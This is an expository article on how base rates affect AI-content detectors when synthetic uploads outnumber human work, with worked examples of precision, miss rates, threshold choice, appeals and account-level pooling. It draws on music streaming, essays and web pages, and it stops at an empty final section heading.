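# Base rates and detector errors when AI-generated content outnumbers human work

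## Synthetic content, detectors and provenance records

Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that AI-generated tracks made up more than half of the new music uploaded to the Paris-based streaming service on the busiest days of June 2026. Deezer measured this with a detector, a program that scores how closely an item resembles the output of generative AI models and flags it if the score is high enough. Listeners see a tag on flagged albums and nothing on the others. Most people will take the tag to mean that a machine made the music and its absence to mean that a person did. How often are these two readings correct when about half of new songs may be AI-generated?

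Synthetic content means songs, essays, images and videos made wholly or mostly by a generative AI model. Deezer receives about 90,000 such tracks a day. At three minutes each, that is 4,500 hours of audio, too much to check by ear, and listening would not settle much anyway. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of studies on text, images and voices, found that people on average do not tell AI-generated from human content reliably better than chance. Universities, email providers, academic publishers and review sites face similar problems, and many of them have also turned to automated detectors.

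### How a detector reaches a verdict

The score rests on traces that models tend to leave. Deezer's program detects artifacts in the audio, usually inaudible, that generative models produce and real recordings rarely contain. Text provides less evidence, and text detectors rely on patterns of wording. Several early ones used perplexity as a signal, which *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes as a measure of how surprising a sequence of words is to a language model. Machine prose tends to have lower perplexity, but so does some human prose, such as that of people writing in a second language or scientists using the stock phrases of their discipline. The score therefore measures how closely a work resembles machine output, and its origin has to be inferred.

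Many detectors show their score as a percentage, which is easy to misread. An instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" next to a student's essay will probably take it as a 98% chance that a model wrote the essay. Schnell points out that the number could equally be a rescaled model score, a percentile within a reference collection, or the fraction of sentences that look machine-made.

To turn scores into verdicts, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the program flags an item. Take 100 songs, of which models made 60 and people made 40, and suppose that a detector with a given threshold sorts them like this (the numbers are invented):

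| | Flagged as synthetic | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic songs | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Human songs | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The rows show how the detector classifies songs of known origin. It flags 54 of the 60 synthetic songs, a **detection rate** of 90%, and misses the other 6, a **miss rate** of 10%. It also flags 2 of the 40 human songs, a **false-positive rate** of 5%.

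A moderator or listener, by contrast, sees only the verdict and wants to infer the song's origin from it, so the columns matter to them. Of the 56 flagged songs, 54 are synthetic, so the **precision** of the flag is about 96%. The 44 songs that the detector lets through form the **unflagged pool**, which users will tend to take for human work. Six of those 44, or roughly one in seven, are synthetic.

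People who quote a detector's error rates nearly always give its miss rate and false-positive rate. Deezer, for example, states that its tool misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. To work out what share of tagged songs are AI-generated, or what share of untagged songs are, one also needs to know how many songs of each kind the tool checked.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. With a lower threshold, the detector in the table might catch 57 synthetic songs instead of 54, but it might also flag 4 human songs instead of 2. Researchers commonly fix the false-positive rate first and accept the resulting detection rate. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), which tests detectors on scientific abstracts, sets the threshold at the 99th percentile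 of the scores of human-written abstracts. The detector therefore flags 1% of human abstracts, and the detection rate is the fraction of AI rewrites that score above the threshold. Buyers of a commercial detector often never see this choice because the vendor has already set a default threshold.

### Origin, permission and quality

At best, a detector's flag shows only whether a model made the work, but people often also take it to mean that somebody broke a rule and that the work is bad.

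Deezer allows AI-generated music and treats fraud as a separate matter. It tags AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, but removes them only if someone has used them for streaming fraud or nobody has played them for six months. Streaming fraud means inflating play counts, typically with automated accounts, to collect royalties, and it can be done with any song. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams on fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, against 8% of streams across the whole catalogue. Yet AI tracks draw only 1 to 3% of all streams. If their share was no higher in 2025, they account for at most about 2.6 of those 8 percentage points, and most of the fraud involved music that Deezer had not identified as synthetic. A company that used its AI detector to identify fraud would miss most of it and wrongly accuse some users of AI tools.

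The gap is even wider in classrooms because rules differ between courses. Schnell lays out the steps from a flag to an accusation: the text resembles machine output, so a model produced it, so this student used a model, so this student broke the rules. Each step needs its own evidence. A student can be the real author of an essay and have used forbidden help, while another can run every line through a grammar checker without breaking the rules.

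*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) defines a text's history separately from whether that history is acceptable. It calls the history "genesis", meaning which pieces came from a person, a model or both, along with the prompts behind them. Genesis is a matter of fact, but whether it is acceptable depends on a standard that somebody has to set, so the same history can pass under one standard and fail under another.

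*Is it Cake or is it AI?* covers several studies in which evaluators mistook AI-generated documents for human work and also thought them better written. Plenty of synthetic content is poor, as is plenty of human content. Detectors don't measure quality, so a platform that wants to keep out dull or worthless material needs another way to identify it.

### Mixed work

The table above has separate rows for synthetic and human songs, but much real work is mixed, meaning that a person and a model both contributed to it. Examples include a draft polished by a chatbot and a song with a human vocal over a generated backing track. SubmitHub, a company that helps musicians pitch their songs to playlists and blogs, ran its AI detector over more than a million tracks released in a single month of 2026. Simpson reports in *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI* that the detector classed 23.2%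 of them as fully AI-generated and another 15.3% as containing AI-generated audio that people had then modified. By the detector's count, the AI share is therefore 23.2% or 38.5%, depending on whether the mixed songs are included.

When SubmitHub also asked artists about the flags, 31% of those whose 2026 releases the detector had marked as containing AI said they had used no AI tools. Some may have been wrongly flagged, some may be hiding their use of AI, and some may have bought a loop without knowing that a model had made it. The denials alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

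Writing can combine human and AI work in a wider range of ways. One person writes an essay and has a model fix the grammar. Another writes every sentence but works from a model's outline. A third gives a model the argument, then rewrites each paragraph of its draft by hand. Schnell lists cases like these and includes the paper itself. GPT-5.6 Pro proposed structures for it and generated parts of the early drafts, while Schnell rewrote most sections, corrected the mathematics and took responsibility for the result. Labeling that paper "human" or "AI" would leave out most of what a reader would want to know about how it was written.

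Whoever runs a detector has to count text written partly by a model as either human or AI-generated, and the choice changes every error rate. Dycke and colleagues formalize one simple rule, which labels a document as AI if the fraction of it that came from a model exceeds some cut-off. An essay that is one-third machine text is AI-generated under a 20% cut-off but human under a 50% cut-off. To see how much this matters, the researchers had 99 people write more than 350 texts in an editor that logged every keystroke-level edit and every prompt. Each participant wrote one text alone and then three with a model that could continue or revise passages on request. Detectors often did well under one definition of "AI-generated" and badly under others.

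The commercial text detectors GPTZero and Pangram both sort documents into "AI", "Mixed" and "Human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that both have very low false-positive rates on essays when only "AI" counts as a flag. GPTZero's false-positive rate rises about tenfold if "Mixed" and its less confident verdicts also count.

Detectors have the most trouble with lightly edited text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tests them at different thresholds on three groups of scientific abstracts: originals, originals lightly edited by a model, and model rewrites of various kinds. No threshold kept the rates of flagged originals, flagged light edits and missed rewrites all low. Across the middle range of thresholds, Pangram flagged about 80% of the lightly edited abstracts and about 15% of the originals. The 15% probably overstates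 the false positives, because some of the originals date from years when researchers may have used AI without saying so. At its middle threshold, GPTZero flagged about half of the light edits and missed 38% of the rewrites. A journal that allows language polishing but forbids machine-written text can't enforce that policy with either program by adjusting the threshold alone.

Provenance checks rely on a record attached to the work, such as a watermark, signed metadata or the uploader's own declaration, rather than judging the work itself. Their results are only as reliable as that record, which may be missing, incomplete or false from the start.

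### Uploads, catalogue and consumption

The table also started from a mixture of 60 synthetic songs and 40 human ones, a synthetic share of 60%. A synthetic share means little unless the set of items it describes is specified.

Deezer's "more than half" figure is a share of new uploads on peak days only. Apple Music reports a lower share, with fully AI-generated tracks making up roughly a third of its monthly uploads, according to Barmack (2026) in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*.

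The synthetic share of the whole catalogue changes much more slowly, because decades of human work are already there. Suppose a service with 100 million human tracks takes in 100,000 new ones a day, half of them synthetic. After a year, about 13% of its catalogue would be synthetic. Deezer's actual share is not public. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports 42 million AI tracks detected between January 2025 and August 2026, but not the total needed to calculate a share.

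In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the errors of the detectors they used. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, a figure that includes mixed as well as synthetic work. Their estimate covers the existing stock of pages, whereas most earlier studies, they note, looked only at newly published ones. The share was 11.6% on the few hundred sites most central in the web's network of links, which include Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least central sites, which include those of small businesses and local clubs as well as personal pages.

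Fully AI-generated tracks get 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer, and Barmack puts their share of listening on Apple Music below 0.5%. Deezer's figure is low partly because the company withholds those tracks from recommendations. A small share of streams can still reach many people. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 brought playlists with at least one fully AI-generated track. In a separate survey across eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

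These shares can differ by a factor of fifty or more on a single service, and each is the right base rate for a different use. The upload share applies to a detector that screens new deliveries. A smaller share applies when the same detector is run over the back catalogue at the same threshold. The consumption share applies to a listener who wonders whether the song now playing is AI-generated, and nearly everything people listen to is still human work.

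When synthetic work is rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong. Schnell gives the example of a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate. If 1 essay in 100 is synthetic, only about 16% of its flags are correct. A common claim is that precision collapses as synthetic content takes over, so that most flags are wrong and the errors fall on human creators. The next section tests whether this claim holds where synthetic work is common.

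## What a rising synthetic share does to a detector's verdicts

The earlier example of 100 songs generalizes to a batch of any size and mixture. Write s for the synthetic share of the batch, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. As fractions of the whole batch, flagged and missed synthetic items are then sd and s(1 − d), while flagged and unflagged human items are (1 − s)f and (1 − s)(1 − f). Division gives the two quantities that matter to someone who sees only the verdict:

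precision = sd / (sd + (1 − s)f)

synthetic fraction of the unflagged pool = s(1 − d) / (s(1 − d) + (1 − s)(1 − f))

Both formulas are applications of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. For a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, they give the following results per 10,000 items:

| Synthetic share | Synthetic, flagged | Human, flagged | Synthetic, missed | Human, let through | Precision | Unflagged pool that is synthetic |
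|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 5 | 9,801 | 49% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 950 | 90 | 50 | 8,910 | 91% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 50 | 250 | 4,950 | 99% | 5% |
| 90% | 8,550 | 10 | 450 | 990 | 99.9% | 31% |
| 99% | 9,405 | 1 | 495 | 99 | 99.99% | 83% |

A detector's precision rises with the synthetic share. When 1% of content is synthetic, about half of its flags are wrong, and at 90% almost none are. But unflagged items become less likely to be human, and at 99% most of them are synthetic.

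A flag multiplies the odds that an item is synthetic by d/f, which is 95 for this detector. The absence of a flag multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f), or about one-twentieth. When 90% of items are synthetic, the odds start at 9 to 1. A flag raises them to 855 to 1, while the absence of a flag lowers them only to about 9 to 20, a 31% chance that the item is synthetic. Once the synthetic share passes about 95%, an unflagged item is more likely synthetic than human. That threshold is higher for a detector that misses fewer synthetic items. With the miss rate that Deezer states, 2 in 1,000, less than 2% of unflagged items would be synthetic at a share of 90%.

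### The base-rate fallacy and its reverse

The belief that precision collapses probably comes from the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging a case by the specific evidence alone and ignoring how common each possibility was to begin with. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) discusses a standard example. In a city where 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night. A witness who identifies each color correctly 80% of the time says the cab was Green. The chance that it really was Green is only 41%, because there are so many Blue cabs that the witness could mistake for Green. In three studies with 147 people in total, the most common answer was 80%, the witness's reliability.

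If the same witness had said "Blue", the chance of a correct identification would have been 96%. Bar-Hillel complains that clinicians do not realize they should have less confidence in a test when it returns a rare verdict than when it returns a common one. By the same rule, a detector's "synthetic" verdict deserves suspicion where 1 essay in 100 is synthetic, and so does its "human" verdict where 9 uploads in 10 are synthetic, because each is the rare verdict in that setting.

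People neglect base rates because base rates seem less relevant to them than information about the particular case, according to *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980). A listener who sees no tag on a song will probably think about the song and the tag's reliability, and much less about what else was uploaded to the service that day.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the argument to software that detects computer break-ins. In its example, a small installation logs a million records a day and suffers two attacks, each affecting about ten records, so only 1 record in 50,000 is part of an attack. Even if the software caught every attack, it could wrongly flag at most 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine, and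 Axelsson expected operators to stop reacting to alarms well before the share fell that low.

Axelsson also wrote down the formula for how far the absence of an alarm can be trusted, and found no problem, since almost everything on the network was harmless. That would change only if intrusions made up something like 30% or more of activity, and Axelsson remarks that an installation in that state would have a serious problem anyway. Music services now receive a larger share of synthetic uploads than that, so the familiar warning about false alarms doesn't apply to their upload queues, though it still holds for collections in which synthetic work is rare. In Schnell's example, 16% of the detector's flags are correct when 1 essay in 100 is synthetic, and 95% are correct when half are.

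### Human creators at a fixed threshold

The second part of the claim is that the errors fall on human creators. As long as the threshold stays the same, a human work's chance of being wrongly flagged is f, whatever the synthetic share. Suppose a service receives 10,000 human songs a day and its detector wrongly flags about 100 of them. If synthetic uploads grow from 100 a day to 90,000, the detector still wrongly flags about 100 human songs a day, although its total flags grow from 195 to 85,600.

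Misses grow from 5 a day to 4,500 as synthetic uploads increase. With this detector, they outnumber wrong flags once the synthetic share passes one in six. On a platform where most content is synthetic, the typical error is therefore a synthetic item that passes as human.

These misses still harm human creators. When 1% of songs are synthetic, a pass from the detector is right more than 99.9% of the time, so a musician can use it as evidence that a song is human-made. When 90% are synthetic, a pass is right 69% of the time, and a listener who cares whether a song is human-made has good reason to doubt it. The musician also loses some of the audience for unflagged music to the 4,500 synthetic songs the detector missed.

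That is a milder harm than a false accusation. False accusations become more common when the platform or its reviewers respond to the higher share of synthetic content, or when the rules change because of it.

### Lowering the threshold to keep the unflagged pool clean

A platform that wants users to trust unflagged work will be tempted to lower the threshold as the synthetic share rises. How many more human works would it flag? The answer depends on how the scores are distributed. A simple model gives human and synthetic works two normal distributions of the same width, far enough apart that one threshold yields the 95% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate used above. The gap is then about four standard deviations. If the platform insists that no more than 5% of the unflagged pool be synthetic, the threshold has to move as follows:

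| Synthetic share | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| 75% | 3.2% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| 99% | 27% | 99.96% | 99.7% |

When 90% of works are synthetic, the detector flags about 8% of human works instead of 1%. At 99%, it flags more than a quarter. Precision hardly changes, because human works have become so scarce that flagging even a quarter of them adds little to the total number of flags. A manager who checks a sample of flagged items by hand would find about 99 in 100 correct in every row, and might conclude that the detector rarely flags human work.

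*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measured the same blind spot in a detector from finance. The detector scans the price of stock-index futures for sudden moves and treats each one as a sign of an economic announcement, which can be checked against official calendars. On the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, which always had an announcement, its precision was 100%. On first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had one, it was 91%. On a wider set of business days, about 10% of which had one, it was 18%. Someone who predicted the third figure by averaging the first two would have expected 95.5%. The detector would have accepted about 36% of time windows in which nothing happened, but a test on the Federal Reserve's dates could not have revealed this because it contained no such windows.

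The equivalent safeguard for a content platform is to test the detector on work that is almost certainly human and report the false-positive rate along with precision. The obvious choice is work that predates capable generative models. Visokay and colleagues used web pages archived before 2022, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* used essays submitted before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

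The normal curves also overstate how well the detector can perform, because they imply that a low enough threshold will catch nearly all synthetic items. Suppose instead that 1% of synthetic items, perhaps ones that people have heavily reworked, have the same distribution of scores as human work. Any threshold lets these through at the same rate as human items. When 90% of all items are synthetic, there are 90 of these for every 1,000 human items, so at least 8% of the unflagged pool will be synthetic at any threshold. A platform that kept lowering its threshold to reach its 5% target would flag more and more human work without ever reaching it.

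According to Schnell, if human and machine texts are equally common, no detector can have an average error below half the overlap between their distributions. Better engineering can bring a detector closer to that limit but can't lower it, because no algorithm can recover information that the text doesn't contain. A longer text may lower the limit by supplying more evidence.

People also seem to lower their threshold for calling something AI-generated. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied a year of posts on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community whose members judge whether images and videos are real. In 285 posts, the submitter knew the answer and challenged the others to find it. The community got 72% right, called 55 real items AI-generated and took 24 AI-generated items for real. Over the year, the odds that it would call a real item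 AI-generated rose by about 16% a month. Its accuracy on AI-generated items improved at a similar rate, though that improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. A falling threshold would produce this pattern, which Elmas connects to people's growing expectation that what they see is AI-generated. Submitters probably choose items that are likely to fool others, so these error rates are a poor guide to ordinary browsing.

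### Appeals when nearly every flag is right

Suppose the platform keeps its original threshold and lets people appeal. At a synthetic share of 90%, 10 of every 8,560 flags fall on human works, or about 1 in 860. A reviewer who knows this and has no other evidence will reject every appeal. If every uploader of a flagged item appealed, that reviewer would be right 99.9% of the time but would wrongly reject everyone whose work was human. At a synthetic share of 1%, half of the flags are wrong, so the same musician, with the same song and score, would have got a serious hearing.

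The reviewer is not committing the base-rate fallacy, because someone who ignored the base rate would be more likely to believe the appellant. But the base rate describes the platform's other uploaders, not the person appealing. Bar-Hillel notes that courts have been reluctant to admit this kind of evidence and often rule it irrelevant, and thinks that some of their objections are sound while others are clearly examples of the fallacy.

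The share of appeals that are justified depends heavily on who appeals. If half of the people with wrongly flagged songs appeal, but only 1 in 100 of the uploaders whose songs are synthetic, the reviewer sees about 5 human appeals for every 86 synthetic ones. That is roughly 1 in 18, compared with 1 in 860 among all flagged songs. Suppose the reviewer then asks for the recording session's project files, which 90% of the human musicians can produce and 1% of the other appellants can fake. About 84% of the people who send files are then innocent. These rates are invented, but the calculation shows that an appeal needs evidence that human creators usually have and others usually lack.

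Running the same detector again adds no evidence, but a second detector that works differently adds a little. Visokay and colleagues ran two on 1.77 million pages from before 2022, one trained on labeled examples and the other based on perplexity. The two detectors shared 5,278 false flags, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. Since the perplexity-based detector flagged only 3% of the English-only human pages, a page wrongly flagged by the trained detector would usually pass the second check. But in a benchmark, about 20% of the synthetic texts that the trained detector caught also passed the second check. With figures like these, a pass on the second check would cut the odds against the appellant from 855 to 1 to about 175 to 1, and the reviewer would still reject the appeal.

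### Prolific creators and errors that cluster

The 1% false-positive rate applies to each work, and most creators make more than one. If the errors are independent, the chance that a person with n human works gets at least one wrong flag is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the false-positive rate. For 100 works at 1%, that is 63%. At the 7.8% rate from the lowered threshold, the chance is 56% after only ten works. A rule that punishes an account for a single flag will therefore punish many productive people even if the detector is good.

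*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* measures how often detectors flag both individual essays and applicants, each of whom submitted at least five essays. At its loosest setting, GPTZero flagged 1.4% of the essays from 2020, and 6.4% of applicants had at least one flagged essay. If errors were independent, five essays per applicant would give 6.8%. For Pangram in 2022, counting its "Mixed" verdicts, 11.9% of applicants had at least one flagged essay, compared with a prediction of about 13%. In both cases the independent model slightly overestimates the number of people affected, as it would if some applicants had several essays flagged.

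Elsewhere errors cluster much more strongly, because a detector responds to features of style that recur throughout a person's work. The best evidence comes from *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), which compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English writers with versions revised by professional editors. The editing changed the language but not the author or content. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the detector Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2% of the originals and 31.6% of the edited versions, while the detector MAGE flagged 16.7% and 7.6%. For several detectors, heavier editing was associated with a larger change in score. By the usual standard, the shifts were large enough to matter in practice for 7 of the 13 detectors tested.

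False-positive rates in that study ranged from 0% to 100%, partly because of the detectors' default thresholds. In a benchmark table reproduced in *Who Writes What* (2025), Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate falls from 47.3% to 1.7% as the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.95. False positives also depend on genre as well as on the writer. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes research in which literature reviews, with their formulaic style, were especially likely to be wrongly flagged. On the web, Visokay and colleagues found that false positives clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates may trigger them. A threshold they had set for a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark texts flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of bilingual ones.

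The same average false-positive rate can affect musicians differently if the errors are clustered. Suppose 10% of musicians have a style that gets 9.1% of their songs wrongly flagged, while the rate for everyone else is 0.1%. The average is still 1%. Among musicians with 100 songs each, about 19% would have at least one wrong flag, compared with 63% if all songs carried the same risk. But nearly every musician in the high-risk group would have at least one, and typically nine. If the platform suspended accounts after three flags, about 8% of these musicians would lose their accounts under equal risk, and about 10% under clustered risk, almost all of them from the high-risk group.

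The clustering can also extend across detectors. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell describes, seven detectors checked 91 human-written essays by non-native English writers. The average false-positive rate was 61.3%, and all seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays. If the detectors had erred independently at that average rate, all seven would have flagged no more than about 3. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures such overlap by dividing the observed rate at which every decision-maker fails the same person by the rate that independent failures would produce. For the seven detectors, that ratio is at least 6. Newer, more varied detectors may overlap less.

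If schools or platforms all used the same detector, a writer whose style it misjudges could get the same wrong verdict everywhere. How much this should count against a shared system is disputed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that using one algorithm for all decisions raises the risk of systematic exclusion, and argues that concerns about people's ability to improve their own outcomes count both for and against it. A shared detector would let the writer contest the error once, but only if somebody has the power to correct it for every user.

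### Judging accounts instead of single items

A large number of uploads exposes productive people to wrong flags, but it also gives a platform strong evidence against accounts that upload synthetic work in bulk. With the detector from the first table, an account with 100 synthetic songs will collect about 95 flags. A human account with 100 songs will collect about 1, and if errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is below one in a million. The platform can set its cut-off anywhere in the wide gap between these two counts.

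Pooling verdicts works even with a poor detector. If a detector catches only 20% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, its verdict on a single item is of little use for an accusation. But on an account with 1,000 items, it would flag about 200 if all were synthetic and about 50 if all were human, with standard deviations of roughly 13 and 7. A cut-off at 100 flags separates the two cases almost perfectly.

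This lets the platform reduce the synthetic share of the unflagged pool without lowering the threshold for everyone. In the batch of 10,000 items with a 90% synthetic share, suppose 8,100 of the 9,000 synthetic items come from bulk uploaders. If the platform identifies those accounts and labels everything on them, the detector has only 900 synthetic and 1,000 human items left to judge. It misses 45 of the synthetic items and wrongly flags 10 of the human ones. The unflagged pool is then about 4% synthetic instead of 31%, and the false-positive rate is still 1%.

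Experiments on social media bots gave similar results. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), every model separated AI-driven accounts from human ones much better than it did individual messages. With 20 messages per account, one model reached an AUC of about 0.97, meaning it would score a randomly chosen bot account above a randomly chosen human one about 97% of the time.

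Meta has used pooling in production. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that ran on every post with more than 500 views, millions a day. On individual posts, its precision was 88.6% and its detection rate 85.3%. Meta combined the results for each creator, identified those who posted AI-generated content excessively, exempted the ones with high engagement, and showed the others' posts less often to new and occasional users. After six weeks, views by occasional users had risen by 0.21%. That result shows that the policy suited these users, but the paper doesn't report how many of the demoted creators Meta had misjudged. The exemption also largely protected popular creators from being demoted by mistake.

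Pooling depends on the errors being at least partly independent. If the works on an account resemble one another, the detector may make the same mistake on many of them. The effective sample size is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of works and r is the correlation between errors on the same account. With r = 0.1, 1,000 songs carry about as much evidence as 10 independent ones. A musician whose production style sets off the detector could collect hundreds of flags, and a reviewer who treated them as separate pieces of evidence would become nearly certain that human work was AI-generated. A platform therefore has to estimate the correlation from accounts it knows to be human before it can set a safe cut-off.

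Accounts also don't always correspond to creators. A distributor may deliver songs by thousands of musicians through one account, and an uploader avoiding notice can spread synthetic songs over many small accounts. To link those accounts, the platform needs evidence that a content detector doesn't analyze, such as payment details.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

Since every threshold lets some errors through, a platform has to decide how bad each kind is. Let H be the cost of wrongly flagging a human item and M the cost of missing a synthetic one. The expected cost per item is

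(1 − s) × f × H + s × (1 − d) × M

The threshold that minimizes expected harm flags an item when its score is at least (1 − s)/s × H/M times as likely among synthetic items as among human ones, where s is the synthetic share, H is the harm of flagging a human item, and M is the harm of missing a synthetic one. As s rises, (1 − s)/s shrinks, so the best threshold falls even if H and M stay the same.

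In the model with two normal distributions, a 1% false-positive rate minimizes the expected harm from errors at a synthetic share of 50% if a wrong flag is about four times as harmful as a miss. With the same weighting, the best false-positive rate rises to about 4% at a share of 90% and 12% at a share of 99%. To justify keeping it at 1%, the platform would have to consider a wrong flag about 35 times as harmful as a miss at 90%, and nearly 400 times as harmful at 99%.

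One can object that this calculation gives each human creator less protection merely because there are fewer of them. The harm from a miss is usually spread over many listeners or readers, while a wrong flag harms one person, who may lose income or reputation. An institution that takes the objection seriously would first fix the false-positive rate, to limit the risk to any innocent person, and accept that a growing share of its unflagged pool will be synthetic. Criminal courts reason in a similar way when they demand strong proof however common the crime is. Such a limit is less important for spam filters, because the sender of a lost message can usually try again.

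The harm from a false flag also depends on what follows it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the strength of the evidence should match the consequences of acting on it, so a score good enough to put an image in a review queue may be far too weak for a public accusation. In the formula, H is small for a review, larger for a visible tag and very large for an expulsion. A platform that uses a single threshold for all three is almost certainly using the wrong one for at least two.

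The platform can also use two thresholds and give no verdict on items that score between them. If 90% of items are synthetic, it could label as synthetic those that score above the original threshold, which has a 1% false-positive rate, and label as human only those below a lower threshold, set so that 95% of the items labeled human are human. Of 10,000 items, about 470 would fall between the two, and 68 of these would be human. The platform would not have called those 68 synthetic, but their makers would still need other evidence to show that the work is theirs.

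## How well detectors and people tell the two apart in controlled tests

The calculations so far used assumed detection and false-positive rates. Researchers measure both rates on works whose origin they know. How good the rates can get depends on how much human and synthetic works differ.

### The least possible error

Suppose 55% of AI-written posts and 45% of human posts contain a certain turn of phrase, and the posts differ in no other way. If half of all posts are AI-written, the best a detector can do with a single post is label it "AI" if it contains the phrase and "human" if it doesn't. It will be wrong 45% of the time.

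**Total variation distance** measures how far apart two such sources are. For each possible work x, take the probability P_H(x) that the human source produces it and the probability P_A(x) that the AI source does, then halve the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|

The distance is 0 if both sources produce every work equally often, and 1 if no work could come from both. In the example it is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. When a work could come from either source, the best detector names the likelier one and is wrong whenever the other produced it. If human and AI works are equally common, those errors add up to

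least average error = (1 − TV) / 2

which is 45% in the example. This is the limit that Schnell describes as half the overlap between the two distributions.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector's miss rate and false-positive rate add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance at every threshold. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, like the one in the last section, can therefore exist only where that distance is at least 0.94.

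When a share s of all works is synthetic, the lowest possible error is the sum, over all works x, of the smaller of s × P_A(x) and (1 − s) × P_H(x). At a share of 90%, even a post without the telltale phrase is more likely to be AI-written than human, so the most accurate rule is to call every post synthetic. The error is then 10%, down from 45% at an even split, but the detector no longer distinguishes AI-written posts from human ones.

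Two theoretical results from 2023 seem to disagree about what this limit means for the future. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues prove that no detector's AUC can exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between AI and human text. At a distance of 0.1, the maximum is about 0.6, barely better than guessing (0.5). As models imitate people more closely, the distance shrinks and even the best possible detector gets worse.

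Chakraborty and colleagues answer that a detector often has more than one text to judge. If all the posts on an account come from the same source, the distance between human and AI accounts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows. In the example, a detector that counts the phrase is wrong about 16% of the time with 100 independent posts and about 1% of the time with 500. The number of posts needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single post, so halving TV quadruples the number of posts needed.

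The two results are compatible, because Sadasivan and colleagues let the distributions converge while the amount of text stays the same, and Chakraborty and colleagues keep the distributions apart and add text. If the distributions were identical, no amount of text would help. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, calls the conclusion drawn from the impossibility result pessimistic because it ignores the length and number of texts. But more text is not always available. A social media account may have hundreds of posts to examine, while a new account may have only a two-line review.

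### Spectral traces in generated music

Nobody can calculate the distance for real songs or essays, because nobody knows the full distributions, but a test can suggest a lower bound. If a detector catches 97% of AI tracks and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, the distance between the sources of those tracks must be about 0.95 or more. Because of how generators build sound, some detectors' results imply a distance close to 1 for unaltered music from a generator they were trained on.

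Most AI music generators work in a compressed internal representation and then expand it into a waveform, often with transposed convolutions, network layers that each multiply the number of audio samples per second. This expansion leaves copies of the signal's spectrum at regular intervals, which show up as small peaks of energy at fixed frequencies. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at Deezer, describe the pattern in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*. A layer that multiplies a sampling rate r by k leaves ⌊k/2⌋ + 1 peaks, spaced r apart. For example, a layer that expands 6,000 samples per second to 48,000 would leave peaks at 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 kHz. Several layers in a row leave a denser pattern.

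The positions of the peaks depend only on the network's design. Dugelay and colleagues describe experiments in which networks of the same design left peaks at the same frequencies even when trained on different music.

The detector that Deezer's researchers published in 2025 looks for these peaks. It averages a track's spectrum over time, which blurs the music and preserves whatever stays at a fixed frequency. It then subtracts a smooth baseline, keeps the band from 5 to 16 kHz, and passes the remaining peaks to a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each frequency a weight and adds up the results. The model has only about 4,000 parameters and was more than 99% accurate in the researchers' own experiments. A reviewer can inspect the weights to see which frequencies led to a flag. Dugelay and colleagues consider this useful when someone contests a false positive.

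### Unseen generators and old recordings

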